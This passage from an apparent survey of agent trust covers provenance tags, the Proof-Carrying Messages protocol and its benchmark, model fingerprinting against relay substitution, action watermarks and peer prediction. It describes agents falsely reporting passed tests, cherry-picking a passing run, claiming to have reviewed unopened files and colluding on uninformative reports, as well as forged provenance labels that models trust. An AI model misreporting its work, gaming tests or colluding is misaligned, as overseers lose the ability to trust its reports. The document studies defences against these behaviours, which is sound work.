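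Claims about completed work need separate evidence, because neither a replay nor a cryptographic proof checks whether the prompt was true. If an operator inserts a fake test result into the prompt, the model may reasonably reply that the tests passed, and both methods will confirm that it produced that reply.

### The privacy cost of one identity

Suppose a personal assistant uses the same identifier at a pharmacy, a bank and a recruitment site. Each sees only its own dealings with the assistant, but any two of them can match their records and learn more about its user. South warns that the traceability that auditors need also lets companies build detailed profiles of people's behaviour. Putting the identifier on a public blockchain makes this worse, because anyone can look it up. AgentDID's checks on an agent's current state may also reveal what the agent is working on, and Xu and colleagues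 leave privacy to future work.

An agent can avoid some of this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For instance, an agent could prove that it has permission to handle medical records without revealing which agent it is. Otsuka and colleagues note that such proofs can also prevent services from linking an agent's visits to each other.

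Complete privacy would make whitewashing easy, because nobody can hold an agent's past against it if nobody can link its visits. One compromise is to give each operator only one identifier per marketplace, and a different one in each, like the once-in-a-lifetime names that Friedman and Resnick proposed. An operator's record would then follow it within a marketplace but not to others, so a fraudster expelled from one could start afresh in the next.

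## Provenance tags on messages and completed work

A planning agent may know who sent a message but not where the claims in it came from. A provenance tag is a label on a message or result that records its source and how it was produced. The coding agent in the refund example could tag "the tests passed" with "source: test server". How much this tag proves depends on who could have written it.

| Tag on "the tests passed" | Who could have written it | What it proves |
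|---|---|---|
| A line of text, "source: test server" | Anyone who can put text in the message | Nothing by itself |
| The coding agent's signature | Anyone with the agent's key | Someone with that key made the claim |
| A record signed by a separate test server | Anyone with the test server's key | The test server recorded a pass |

Tags can also keep an agent from confusing guesses with facts. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a proposal for agents with long-term memory, distinguishes among records grounded in a sensor or an authenticated message, records derived from other records, and unverified material such as a model's hypothesis. A record can change category only if it meets set conditions. Without this rule, an agent could save a guess and later treat it as a fact.

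It also helps if each tag lists the records behind it. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, use these links to count original sources. A record with no parents is its own source, and any other record has the sources of its parents:

Roots(r) = {r} if r has no parents, otherwise the union of Roots(p) over its parents p

In the earlier example of a spreading false report, the repair status, the refund and the bookkeeping entry all trace back to what the coding agent wrote. A support agent that follows the links finds that its three apparent sources are one. It will miscount the sources if somebody leaves out a link, and separate sources can still share an error.

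### How models respond to labels in text

Most tags reach a language model as text, mixed in with everything else it reads. Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured the effect of such tags in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. In one part of the study, nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families solved arithmetic problems while the prompt supplied an answer, either as a tool's output or as a remark by the user. For 4 × 28 + 15, the supplied answer might be 137 instead of the correct 127.

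All nine models adopted wrong answers more readily from a tool than from a user, with odds about 3 to 107 times as high, depending on the model. The tool's name made little difference. Among the user's remarks, "my calculator showed" was more persuasive than "I believe the answer is" in every model, typically by about 18 percentage points, although the phrase doesn't prove that anyone used a calculator.

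Kawada and Kellis define claimed provenance as whatever a text asserts about its own origin. They distinguish it from role-based provenance, which is the message's place in the conversation (such as the slot for tool results), and from authenticated provenance, which something outside the text establishes. They prove that if the same text could have come from a tool or a user, a model that reads only the text can't always tell which. Anyone who can write that text therefore gets the extra trust the model gives to tools. They describe a remedy in which a program outside the conversation checks the tool's output cryptographically, using a key the writer doesn't have.

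Warnings about bad sources don't work reliably either. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models one reliable and one unreliable source, told them to ignore the unreliable one, and asked for a summary. No model completely kept the unreliable source out of its summaries, according to another model that judged them. The tested models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old.

A model that can spot a bad answer may still use it. Kawada and Kellis gave models logic puzzles with proposed solutions. Models that had correctly rejected a solution when asked to judge it adopted the same solution in 93–100% of cases when it was presented as evidence. The judging and the solving were separate trials, so the models couldn't see their own verdicts when solving. Still, the result suggests that a receiver shouldn't rely on the model to enforce a tag.

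In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a fixed program ranks each source by trust and chooses which operation runs, using only trusted inputs. Less trusted text can inform an answer but isn't supposed to override a more trusted source. Shkolnikov proves that untrusted text can't choose the operation, but has only test results for how well the answer's wording resists manipulation. With one Gemma 4 model, the defended rate rose from 27% to 94% on a test set, and it was 87% against attackers who adapted to the defence.

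Alpay and Alpay propose a program that filters records before the model sees them. An excluded summary can't mislead the model, but the filter works only if someone labelled the records correctly.

### How Proof-Carrying Messages work

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), also uses code to do the checking. It is named after proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe. PCM's evidence is less strict than a mathematical proof and consists of log records that someone other than the agent wrote.

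Suppose the coding agent uses PCM to report to the planning agent.

1. The coding agent asks to run the refund tests. The request goes first to the signer, a separate service that holds all the signing keys. The signer allows the request and records its decision in a log that the agent can't write to.
2. An executor, another separate program, runs the tests and reports the result to the signer, which adds it to the log.
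3. The coding agent asks for authority to request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for the next hour. The signer puts these terms to Alice, the shop's manager. She approves them, and the signer logs her answer and issues a signed permit, called a grant.
4. The coding agent writes its message. It contains a request for $120, the claims that the tests passed and that Alice approved, the grant, and the log records behind each claim.
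5. The signer adds the time and a random number, then signs the message. It signs only in the name of the agent that is asking, and it doesn't check whether the claims are true.
6. The planning agent's software checks the signature, the grant and the records, using a public key that it already trusts. It doesn't need to contact the signer or anyone else.

If the coding agent had run the tests itself, the signer would have logged the result as the agent's own report. The agent can write anything in that report, including a false claim that an executor produced the result, but the planning agent's software reads only the signer's label, which is based on who delivered the result.

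### Proving that a record is in the log

The planning agent receives only a few records from the log, so it needs a way to check that they belong to the log. PCM uses a Merkle tree for this, as public logs of website certificates do. Suppose the log has eight records. The signer hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs, which gives four hashes, then two, then one. The last hash is called the root, and changing any record would change it. The signer signs the root together with the number of records.

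To show that record 3 is in the log, the coding agent sends that record and three hashes: one for record 4, one for records 1 and 2 combined, and one for records 5 to 8 combined. The planning agent's software hashes record 3, combines the result with the other hashes in order, and compares the final hash with the signed root. If the two match, record 3 is in the log. The number of hashes sent grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so a proof for a log with a million records needs 20.

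The log also hides the details of each action behind a hash-like commitment, so the coding agent can reveal the command that ran the tests without revealing what else it did.

### Proven, unproven and failed

The planning agent's software gives each claim one of three results:

- Proven means that an independent record in the log shows exactly what the claim states.
- Unproven means that there is no evidence, that the only evidence is the agent's own report, or that the record shows less than the claim. For example, a record of an attempt to contact a website doesn't prove that the agent reached it.
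- Failed means that the claim is badly formed, that the evidence doesn't check out, or that no record in it supports the claim.

The software rejects the whole message if any claim fails. If no claim fails but at least one is unproven, it returns "accept-unproven", and the receiver is supposed to treat the unproven claims as only the sender's word.

A careful liar can often avoid a "failed" result, because the planning agent sees only the records that the sender attaches. A sender whose tests failed can attach nothing and get "unproven" instead. The shop should therefore require "proven" before it pays. PCM has a strict mode for this, which rejects a message if a required claim isn't proven.

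Ghosh also suggests showing the model each claim with a note such as "proven" or "the sender says". The note would be accurate, but it would still be a text label, and the experiments on such labels give little reason to rely on it. Software should block the payment regardless of how the model interprets the note.

### Approvals that can only narrow

To prove an approval, the sender must supply three linked records: Alice's answer, the signer's question to her, and the action the question was about. An earlier version of PCM left receivers to compare the approved action with the requested one. In Ghosh's test, a receiver that checked only the verdict accepted Alice's approval of a $5 refund as authority for a $50 one. A sender can now ask the software to make this comparison, and if the receiver requires an approval, that approval counts only if it passes.

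If Alice's grant allows delegation, the coding agent can pass part of its authority to a payment agent. The signer compares the new grant with the old one before signing, and the receiver repeats the comparison. The new grant must keep or tighten every limit in the old one, and it must expire no later. For example, a grant for "up to $200 on order 81" allows a new one for "up to $120 on order 81", but not one for "up to $120", because that drops the restriction to one order.

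The comparison uses a fixed table, so it rejects some harmless changes. If the old grant specifies order 81 exactly, the new one can't use "at least 81 and at most 81", although this means the same thing. Ghosh accepts this so that every receiver reaches the same answer.

PCM has no way to cancel a grant, so the signer only issues grants that last 24 hours or less. A grant's limits apply to each request separately, so a grant for up to $200 doesn't by itself prevent two requests for $120. The payment service still has to ensure that it refunds each order only once.

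### The test and its results

Ghosh built the benchmark by running real test suites, fetching pages from a local web server, writing files and recording approvals. A program then generated 926 messages about these events, 712 of them false. The false messages describe events that never happened, report failed tests as passes, use forged records, repeat old messages or exceed a grant. Each message's label came from what had happened, not from PCM's verdict.

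Of the 712 false messages, PCM rejected 626, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10, or 1.4%. Plain A2A accepted all 712, and the models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712. PCM took about 1 millisecond to check a message.

Three of the six show why signatures aren't enough. RFC 9421, a standard for signing web requests, identifies the sender and can catch repeated messages. SCITT, a standard for transparency logs, can prove that a record is in a log but has no rule for deciding whether the record supports the claim. AP2, a payment protocol, carries signed permission to buy something but no evidence about tests, websites or files.

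| Kind of false message | Number | Accepted with RFC 9421 | With SCITT | With AP2 | With PCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about an event | 192 | 192 | 182 | 146 | 0 |
| Forged or misused evidence | 265 | 265 | 113 | 208 | 0 |
| False authority | 90 | 90 | 90 | 21 | 0 |
| Repeated or misdirected message | 50 | 20 | 50 | 36 | 0 |
| Misleading format | 96 | 96 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| Other | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
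| Outdated evidence | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 712 | 682 | 550 | 504 | 10 |

A receiver that accepted only messages passing all three of these checks would still have accepted 365 false messages (51.3%).

Ghosh designed PCM, modelled its rivals and chose which kinds of lies to test. The zeros in the last column come from a second run. In the first, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages (3.3%), and 13 of those did not involve outdated evidence. Ghosh fixed the faults, added 47 messages and reran the test. The zeros therefore show that PCM now handles the lies Ghosh thought of, but it might still accept other kinds.

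There doesn't seem to be an independent test yet. A second verification program that shares no code with the first reached the same verdict on all 926 messages. This is good evidence that the rules are clear enough to implement twice, but it comes from the same project.

PCM also missed two of the four targets that Ghosh set before the first run. One was to accept no false messages. The other was to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had independent evidence, and PCM proved 97.4%. It failed two honest claims about contacting a website because the site returned "page not found" and the executor logged the fetch as an error, even though the agent had reached the site.

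The 1.4% depends on the mix of lies in the test, so a shop should not expect the same rate in practice. PCM accepted all 10 messages whose evidence was real but out of date. If half of the false messages a shop received were of this kind, PCM would accept about half of the false messages. The test also counts the 76 unproven messages as caught. A receiver that acted on those too would have been fooled by 86 of the 712, or about 12%.

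### Outdated evidence

Ghosh's introduction describes all ten errors as outdated test results, but the detailed results list two kinds. In five cases, the sender cited a passing test result, but the code had since changed and the tests now failed. In the other five, the agent wrote a file twice and cited the first version.

PCM accepted these messages because its claims are about the past. "The tests passed" means that a test run succeeded at some point, which was true. Nothing in the record shows that the result still holds. Coding agents change code and rerun tests all the time, so an honest agent could easily make the same mistake.

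Receivers can already guard against outdated evidence in a few ways. The planning agent can refuse evidence above a certain age, though tests that passed may fail a minute later. If it knows when the code last changed, it can refuse any evidence from before that change. For a file, it can hash its own copy and compare the result with the hash in the claim, which shows conclusively whether the claim is about the same version.

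Ghosh has designed two further remedies for a later version. In one, the signer adds to each message the position of the newest record in the agent's session, and the sender has to attach every record from the claimed event up to that point, so a later failure would be visible. Each record adds about 1 kilobyte, so a message sent 500 records after the claimed event would grow by about half a megabyte. The records still wouldn't show changes made by other programs or tests run in other sessions.

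In the other remedy, the executor runs the tests on a fresh copy of one named version of the code and records that version's identifier. The shop then checks that the identifier matches the version it is about to install. This seems to fit the refund example better, because the shop only needs to know about the version it is installing, and a failure on a different one may not matter.

### Selective evidence

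The sender also chooses which records to disclose. PCM can prove that a test run succeeded, but not that no other run failed. Suppose a faulty repair fails the tests 90% of the time, perhaps because the bug depends on timing. If the coding agent runs the tests ten times, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

It can then attach only the record of the passing run. Attaching every later record wouldn't reveal the failures, because they came before the pass. The shop could decide in advance to accept only the first run on each version, or it could ask the executor for five runs and all five results.

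Claims of completeness are even harder to verify. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often claim to have reviewed files they never opened. PCM has no claim type for reviewing files, since its four types cover passed tests, approvals, contacted websites and written files. A complete log of which files an agent opened would expose the simplest overclaims, provided the agent had no other way to read them. The log couldn't confirm the statement "I found no other problems", because that depends on what the agent noticed in the files.

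### Who has to be trusted

PCM moves trust from the agent to the signer. The signer uses one key for messages, grants and log records, so anyone with that key can forge all three. Ghosh lists a separate key for messages and grants as future work.

Outside parties called witnesses can limit the damage. A witness adds its own signature to the log's root only if the log still contains everything that the witness saw before. This can expose a signer that rewrites its history, but not one that records a false result from the start. Alpay and Alpay give a short proof that no check on a signature can determine whether the signed statement is true. The same signed statement could be true in one world and a mistake in another. Software that sees only the statement and its signature has the same information in both worlds, so it can't be right in both.

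Ghosh requires only that the signer and the executor be out of the agent's reach, for instance on a different machine. If the coding agent's operator runs both, PCM protects the shop from an agent that is mistaken or controlled by an attacker, but hardly at all from the operator, which earns a fee for each finished repair. The shop would do better to run the tests on its own executor, or on one owned by a company both sides trust.

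The service an agent calls could also provide the record. Ghosh describes a related proposal, Notarized Agents, in which each service signs a receipt for what the agent did there. A payment company's receipt for a refund doesn't depend on the agent's operator. But every service has to take part, whereas PCM works with services that don't support it.

### What a passed test proves

Even with an honest signer and fresh evidence, a proven "tests passed" claim shows only that one exact command finished without an error. Some commands do that even when tests fail, so PCM accepts only plain commands that start a recognised test program. A test program can still finish successfully without running any tests, and its settings may come from files the agent wrote.

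Ghosh therefore requires the receiver to compare the command with a list of those it accepts. The shop should go further and supply the tests and settings itself, so that a proven claim means the repair passed the shop's own tests. If none of those tests covers the kind of refund order 81 needs, the repair can pass them all and still not fix the bug.

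## Behavioural fingerprints of models

A test server can show that a repair passed the shop's tests, but not which model wrote it. The coding agent's operator may have switched to a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Many operators buy access to models through relays, companies that resell other companies' models, and a relay can make the same switch without telling the operator. Signed credentials don't reveal a switch, and hardware attestation works only if whoever runs the model cooperates. A buyer can instead look for a behavioural fingerprint, a repeatable pattern in a model's outputs or actions that distinguishes it from other models.

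### Why asking the model doesn't work

Asking an agent which model it is makes an unreliable test, because many models answer incorrectly. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that claimed another company's identity mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, probably because many models learn from text written by these companies' models.

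Some models are better at identifying themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, though they never gave their exact model name. But newer models still misidentify themselves. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

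A dishonest relay can also tell the model what to say. When Tian added a system prompt (instructions that a provider puts before the user's message) like those a relay might use, every substitute claimed to be the advertised model. A model's answer about its identity is therefore easy to fake, and an honest relay selling DeepSeek would often fail the test.

### How to take a fingerprint

Fingerprinting relies on what models do rather than what they say they are. It usually takes five steps:

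1. Choose probes, which are questions or tasks that models handle differently.
2. Collect reference behaviour by giving the probes to each known model many times, through a source the tester trusts, such as the developer's own service.
3. Turn the behaviour into features, which are numbers such as how often a model gives each answer.
4. Give the probes to the suspect agent and compare its features with each reference.
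5. Set a threshold for how close a match must be, and answer "unknown" if no model reaches it.

Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, show why the choice of probe matters. They asked four models which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa, and all four chose the lion in all 20 attempts. When they changed the prompt to "Choose one African animal", GPT-5.6 Luna always chose the giraffe and Kimi K2.6 always chose the lion. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the elephant 18 times and the giraffe twice, while Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly chose the zebra.

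At these frequencies, GPT-5.6 Luna is ten times as likely as Claude Sonnet 5 to answer "giraffe". If a second, independent question had an answer with the same ratio, Luna would be a hundred times as likely to give both answers. Yan and colleagues used ten questions to identify which of 25 models was answering, with an average accuracy of 99.0%.

That figure assumes the agent runs one of the 25 models. If the method couldn't answer "unknown", it would always name one of them, even if the agent used an untested model.

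### Fingerprints of coding agents

A coding agent may give its user only finished code, and its harness affects how it works. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines how the agent does a job. Its method, LIDAR, uses three pairs of small coding tasks. The tasks in each pair require the same repair but differ in one condition.

| Pair | Task | What changes in the second version | What it tests |
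|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | Fix a function that mishandles blank text | The agent must run the tests before finishing | Whether and how it checks its own work |
| Recover | Run the tests, then fix a faulty function | The first test run fails with a temporary error | Whether it retries, investigates or changes something |
| Resolve | Make usernames lower-case, and follow the instructions if a test conflicts | One test requires the original capital letters | Whether it follows the instructions or tries to satisfy the test |

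The differences can be ordinary. In one run of the first task, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 also reread the file after editing it. MiniMax M3 looked up where else the code used the function and ran the tests.

Each sample consists of six runs, one for each version of each task. LIDAR turns each sample into 272 numbers. Of these, 144 describe what happened in particular versions, such as whether the agent ran a check after its last edit. The other 128 are averages and measures of variation across the six runs. Wang, Xie and colleagues collected 15 reference samples for each model in each harness.

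To compare a new sample with a model, LIDAR calculates its distance dᵢ from each of the model's n reference points. These points are the reference samples, moved three quarters of the way towards the model's average to reduce the effect of one-off behaviour. The distance allows for features that normally vary a lot or vary together. The score is

log[(1/n) Σ exp(−dᵢ²/2t)]

where t sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The model with the highest score is the best match.

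Wang, Xie and colleagues tested LIDAR, their method for identifying models, on 24 models from eight families. When every model was in the reference library, LIDAR identified the correct one 91.39% of the time in the OpenCode harness, 96.30% in mini-swe-agent and 98.89% in OpenHands. The best of three earlier methods scored between 67% and 81%. The mini-swe-agent result is probably the fairest test, because the team chose LIDAR's features and settings using the other two harnesses.

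Unknown models made the task much harder. With 16 models in the library and four others reserved for the final test, LIDAR correctly identified and accepted 71–76% of samples from known models, depending on the harness, and wrongly accepted 12–15% of samples from unknown ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on known and unknown models, was about 80%.

An honest operator using a known model would therefore not be matched correctly at least 24% of the time, so an "unknown" result is a poor reason to accuse anyone. A stricter way of setting the threshold cut wrong acceptances to 2.5%, but correct acceptances fell to 59%.

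The shop in the refund example couldn't easily use LIDAR on the coding agent it hired, because the method assumes that the tester runs the harness on its own computer and that only the model is remote. LIDAR suits an operator checking its model supplier better than a customer checking an operator, whose harness may be unknown.

### Clicks and tool choices

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website can identify the model behind an agent from the agent's actions on the site. They recorded the clicks, scrolls, key presses and timing of agents running 14 models on Wikipedia and Amazon tasks. They report a macro F1 of up to 96%, a score that penalises both missed sessions and wrong identifications and gives every model equal weight.

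The detailed results are less impressive than this figure suggests, because 96.1% was the score for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of four sets of tasks. The macro F1 averaged over the four sets was 0.75. The lowest score for any model was 45.4%, which is still far above the roughly 7% expected from guessing.

Timing was the strongest clue to a model's identity. Random delays between actions made identification much less accurate, but accuracy largely recovered once the classifier that guesses the model had trained on delayed sessions. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, but training on both gave scores of 0.74 to 0.81.

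The classifier again had trouble recognising models it had not trained on. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, but when it was left out, the classifier did worse than chance at detecting it as unfamiliar in three of the four sets. A model that is easy to tell apart from others in training can still be mistaken for one of them when the classifier has never seen it.

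In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use an agent's choice of tools to check whether a service runs the model it advertises. For example, they might ask a model to schedule a meeting and offer it several calendar tools that do the same job under different names. They send 20 such requests, 50 times each, to both the suspect service and a trusted copy of the advertised model. This takes 1,000 queries per service and typically costs less than a dollar.

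The fingerprint is the share of times the model picks each tool for a given request. Suppose the trusted copy picks three tools 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, and the suspect picks them 50%, 30% and 20%. The squared distance between their fingerprints for that request is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14.

AgentProv combines these distances over all the requests and checks whether chance could explain the result. If the same model produced both sets of choices, it wouldn't matter which set each choice came from. So the program shuffles the choices between the sets 1,000 times and raises an alarm only if the original combined distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

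AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 small open-weight models and never rejected a model when comparing it with itself. Its main advantage over text-based tests is that hidden system prompts affect it less. Wang, Zhao and colleagues added three system prompts to each of five models, so any alarm in these 15 tests was false. AgentProv raised one false alarm (7%), while two text-based tests raised ten (67%) and eight (53%). Adding a single space made one of the text-based tests reject three of the five models. Fifteen tests are too few for a precise error rate, but the difference is large.

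Of nine commercial services, AgentProv accepted seven, while one text test accepted one and the other accepted two. Nobody outside those companies knows which models they were running, so this doesn't show which test was right. AgentProv can also miss partial substitution. In both pairs of models tested, it raised no alarm when the genuine model answered half the requests.

### When one model takes on another's style

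These methods usually take their reference samples from new conversations, but models can behave differently in long ones. Tian found that when one model continues a conversation that another began, it takes on the other model's style.

A relay can save money by switching to a cheaper model partway through a conversation. The customer's program resends the whole conversation with every message, so later messages use more computing resources. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the models' input text, and switching to a cheaper model after turn four cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

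Tian measured how often a text classifier caught a cheaper model standing in for the advertised one, at a threshold intended to give 5% false alarms. With Claude Sonnet as the advertised model, the detection rate in the cheaper model's own conversations was 0.97 for a DeepSeek model and 0.87 for Claude Haiku. When Sonnet had written the first four turns, the rates fell to 0.72 and 0.54. The drop was much smaller when the advertised model was GPT-6.1 Sol.

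To find the cause, Tian rewrote the earlier turns without changing the user's next message. Much of the effect disappeared when another model paraphrased those turns. Rewriting them in a third model's style made the reply more like that model's, so the cause seems to be style rather than content. Training the classifier on switched conversations raised the detection rate for DeepSeek from 0.72 to 0.83 but made little difference for Haiku.

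Long conversations can also make an honest model look like an impostor. One common probe asks for a random digit. Gemma-3-27B answered 3 in 94% of cases in new conversations, but 7 in 77% of cases after a long conversation. When random-number probes used references from new conversations, they flagged the genuine Gemma in every long session and the genuine Sonnet in 28% of them. A standard test that compares text samples rejected each of nine honest models in at least 55% of repetitions.

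These probes still caught every substitute, but a relay could easily recognise them, since customers rarely ask a chatbot to pick a digit. A simple program detected 98% of probes of several common kinds and mistook 1% of ordinary requests for probes. A relay could therefore answer the probes with the advertised model and everything else with a cheaper one.

### Comparing answers to the same conversation

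Tian's solution, LINEUP, compares the suspect reply with the advertised model's replies to the same conversation. For each turn being checked, the tester sends the full conversation to the model's official service four times. A program scores how typical the suspect reply and the four official replies each are of the advertised model, and the tester ranks the suspect reply among the five.

If the relay is honest, the same model wrote all five replies under the same conditions, so the suspect reply is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fifth. This holds even if the scoring program is bad, so a bad program doesn't increase false alarms, though it does make substitutes harder to catch.

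With m reference replies and no ties, the result for one turn is

u = (number of references that score lower + V)/(m + 1)

V is a random number between 0 and 1 that spreads the possible results evenly. For an honest relay, u is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and is below 0.05 5% of the time. A low u means the reply looks less like the advertised model than the references do.

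One turn isn't enough to detect a substitute reliably, because even if its reply always came last, u would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 and would fall below 0.05 only a quarter of the time. LINEUP therefore combines k turns by calculating −2 Σ ln u. For four turns, it raises an alarm if the total exceeds 15.5, which would happen 5% of the time with an honest relay and about 96% of the time with a substitute that always came last.

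Real substitutes don't always come last. In tests on six pairs of models, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as the advertised models, LINEUP detected 81% of substitute sessions after four turns. It wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions, close to the intended 5%. The 16 reference replies cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol. The relay can't recognise the test because the messages it receives are part of an ordinary conversation.

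The guarantee holds only if the references and replies are collected with the same settings at about the same time. In an earlier run, Tian collected the references two to four days after the replies, and LINEUP flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. LINEUP also requires access to the official model. It detected substitutes no better than a well-calibrated ordinary threshold, which caught 77% of them on the same sessions, though the difference between the two methods may be chance. But calibrating that threshold requires recent sessions known to be honest, which testers rarely have.

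Tian studied chat, so it isn't clear how well these results apply to agents that use tools. LIDAR starts a new session for each task to avoid inherited style, so it can't detect a switch that happens only in long sessions.

### What a 5% false-alarm rate means

When few sessions involve a substitute model, most alarms can be false even if the method rarely flags an honest session. Suppose a buyer tests 10,000 sessions, 1% of which involve a substitute, with a method that catches 81% of substitutions and wrongly flags 5% of honest sessions. The method flags 81 of the 100 substituted sessions and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 81 of its 576 alarms, or 14%, are correct.

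In general, let r be the share of sessions with a substitute, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

rd/[rd + (1 − r)f]

| Sessions with a substitute | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 33% | 89% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. Wang, Zhao and colleagues cite a survey in which 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama models didn't match their references, and another in which 45.8% of the services tested failed an identity check. These are counts of alarms, not confirmed substitutions. The first survey used the text test that raised ten false alarms in the 15 system-prompt tests, so hidden prompts could explain some of the mismatches it found.

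A buyer can test flagged services again. If the substitution rate is 1% and errors in the two tests are independent, a second alarm raises the chance of a real substitution from 14% to about 73%. But the errors may not be independent, because an honest service with unusual settings could trigger both alarms. A buyer should therefore ask about the settings before accusing the service.

### Watermarks in agents' actions

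A fingerprint is a pattern a tester finds in a model's existing behaviour, whereas a watermark is one an owner inserts. Many watermarks change the model's choice of words, but this does little to mark an agent's actions. According to *LoRo-Mark* (2026), designers have put agent watermarks in plans, sequences of actions and stored memories.

Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, propose a watermark called AgentAnchor that lets an owner show that a log came from its agent. At each suitable step:

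1. The agent's model assigns a probability to each available action.
2. A hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute combines the key, a new public identifier for the session and a rough category for each recent observation. The result divides the actions into two groups that look random to anyone without the key.
3. The agent favours one of the groups. Which one it favours depends on a code that identifies the owner.
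4. The log records the action and the original probabilities, but not the groups.

To favour a group of actions, the agent multiplies the probability of each action in it by e^λ and every other probability by e^(−λ), then rescales them all so they add up to 1. A limit on the total change determines λ. If each group starts at 50%, the study's limit lets the favoured group rise to about 91%. This can noticeably change the agent's behaviour, and Rahaman and colleagues don't claim that a watermarked agent works as well as an ordinary one.

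A verifier with the secret key can later reconstruct the groups from the log and check whether the actions favour the expected ones. It repeats the check with 1,999 random keys. It attributes the log to an owner only if at most one random key fits as well as the secret key and the evidence points to a single owner. Otherwise it gives no answer.

The verifier correctly attributed 42 of 50 single logs from simulated household tasks, and all ten groups when it pooled the logs in fives. It didn't attribute any unmarked log to the owner. In a simulated online shop, it attributed only 13 of 30 single logs but all six groups of five. All the tests used one small Gemma model.

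The session identifier makes the watermark hard to forge. Someone who reads enough logs might learn which actions the watermark favours and use them in a fake log, but a new identifier changes which actions are favoured. After studying 200 logs, a simulated forger got none of 50 fake logs attributed to the owner when the identifiers were new, and 25 of 50 when it had already seen the identifiers in use.

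The owner therefore needs a reliable way to issue new identifiers. The verifier also has to trust the probabilities in the log and everyone who holds the secret key, because any key holder could forge the mark. A missing watermark proves little, since removing the session identifier from a log makes attribution impossible.

*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark that hides an identifier in an agent's planning choices without changing how often the agent makes each choice overall. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents one that uses patterns running from one action to the next, so that the mark can survive if part of the log is missing.

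### What a match supports

A fingerprint match is evidence of which model family an agent uses, and sometimes which version, though the family is usually easier to establish. For seven of the eight families with more than one model in AgentProv's tests, the average distance between models from different families was 1.8 to 3 times the distance within the family.

The exception was Hermes, a family made by further training other companies' models. Each Hermes model resembled the model it came from more than it resembled the other Hermes models. A match can therefore miss changes made by later training, including changes that matter to the buyer.

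A matching fingerprint doesn't prove a model's identity, because a provider can train a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, as Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) report in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that testers keep some probes secret and replace them often.

Even a correct match doesn't identify the operator, because thousands of companies can use the same model. It doesn't identify the instance either, since a copy of the coding agent running the same model should have the same fingerprint. The shop still needs signed credentials to learn who is answering.

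Repeated fingerprinting can still tell a buyer when to rerun the tests behind an agent's advertised reliability, because it can show that the agent's behaviour has changed while its advertised model has stayed the same. But a stable fingerprint doesn't make the agent's reports true. The shop could confirm that the coding agent runs the model it advertises and still receive a false report that the tests passed.

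## Testing honesty when the facts cannot be checked

A team can check an agent's report that "the tests passed" by running the tests again. It has no such check for a report that a design will be easy to maintain, or that a reply to an angry customer has the right tone, because no log shows whether these judgements are correct and nobody has an answer key from which to make hidden tests. The team can still compare what several agents say about the same design, and whoever runs a model can look for signs of a false report in its internal workings.

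### Paying agents to agree

Suppose the shop hires two agents to judge repair designs. Half the designs are good, each agent judges correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If both report honestly, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

If the shop pays two agents each time they agree, they can earn more by both saying "good" every time without reading anything, because they then always agree.

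Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better method in 2005, called peer prediction. It pays an agent according to how well its report predicts the other agent's report. If the first agent thinks a design is good, there is a 68% chance that an honest second agent will too. The shop therefore treats "good" as a 68% forecast that the second agent will say "good", and "bad" as a 32% forecast. It might pay $1 minus the square of the forecast's error. For an agent that thinks the design is good:

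- Saying "good" earns 1 − (0.68 × 0.32² + 0.32 × 0.68²), or about 78 cents on average.
- Saying "bad" earns about 65 cents.

Honesty is an equilibrium, since neither agent gains by lying while the other is honest. But it is also an equilibrium for both agents to always say "good", which earns them about 90 cents each. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research in economic theory, notes that uninformative equilibria can pay at least as well as honest ones. It also describes a failed scheme for rewarding honest grades, in which honesty earned nothing extra because the score didn't depend on what the grader had observed.

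### Subtracting blind agreement

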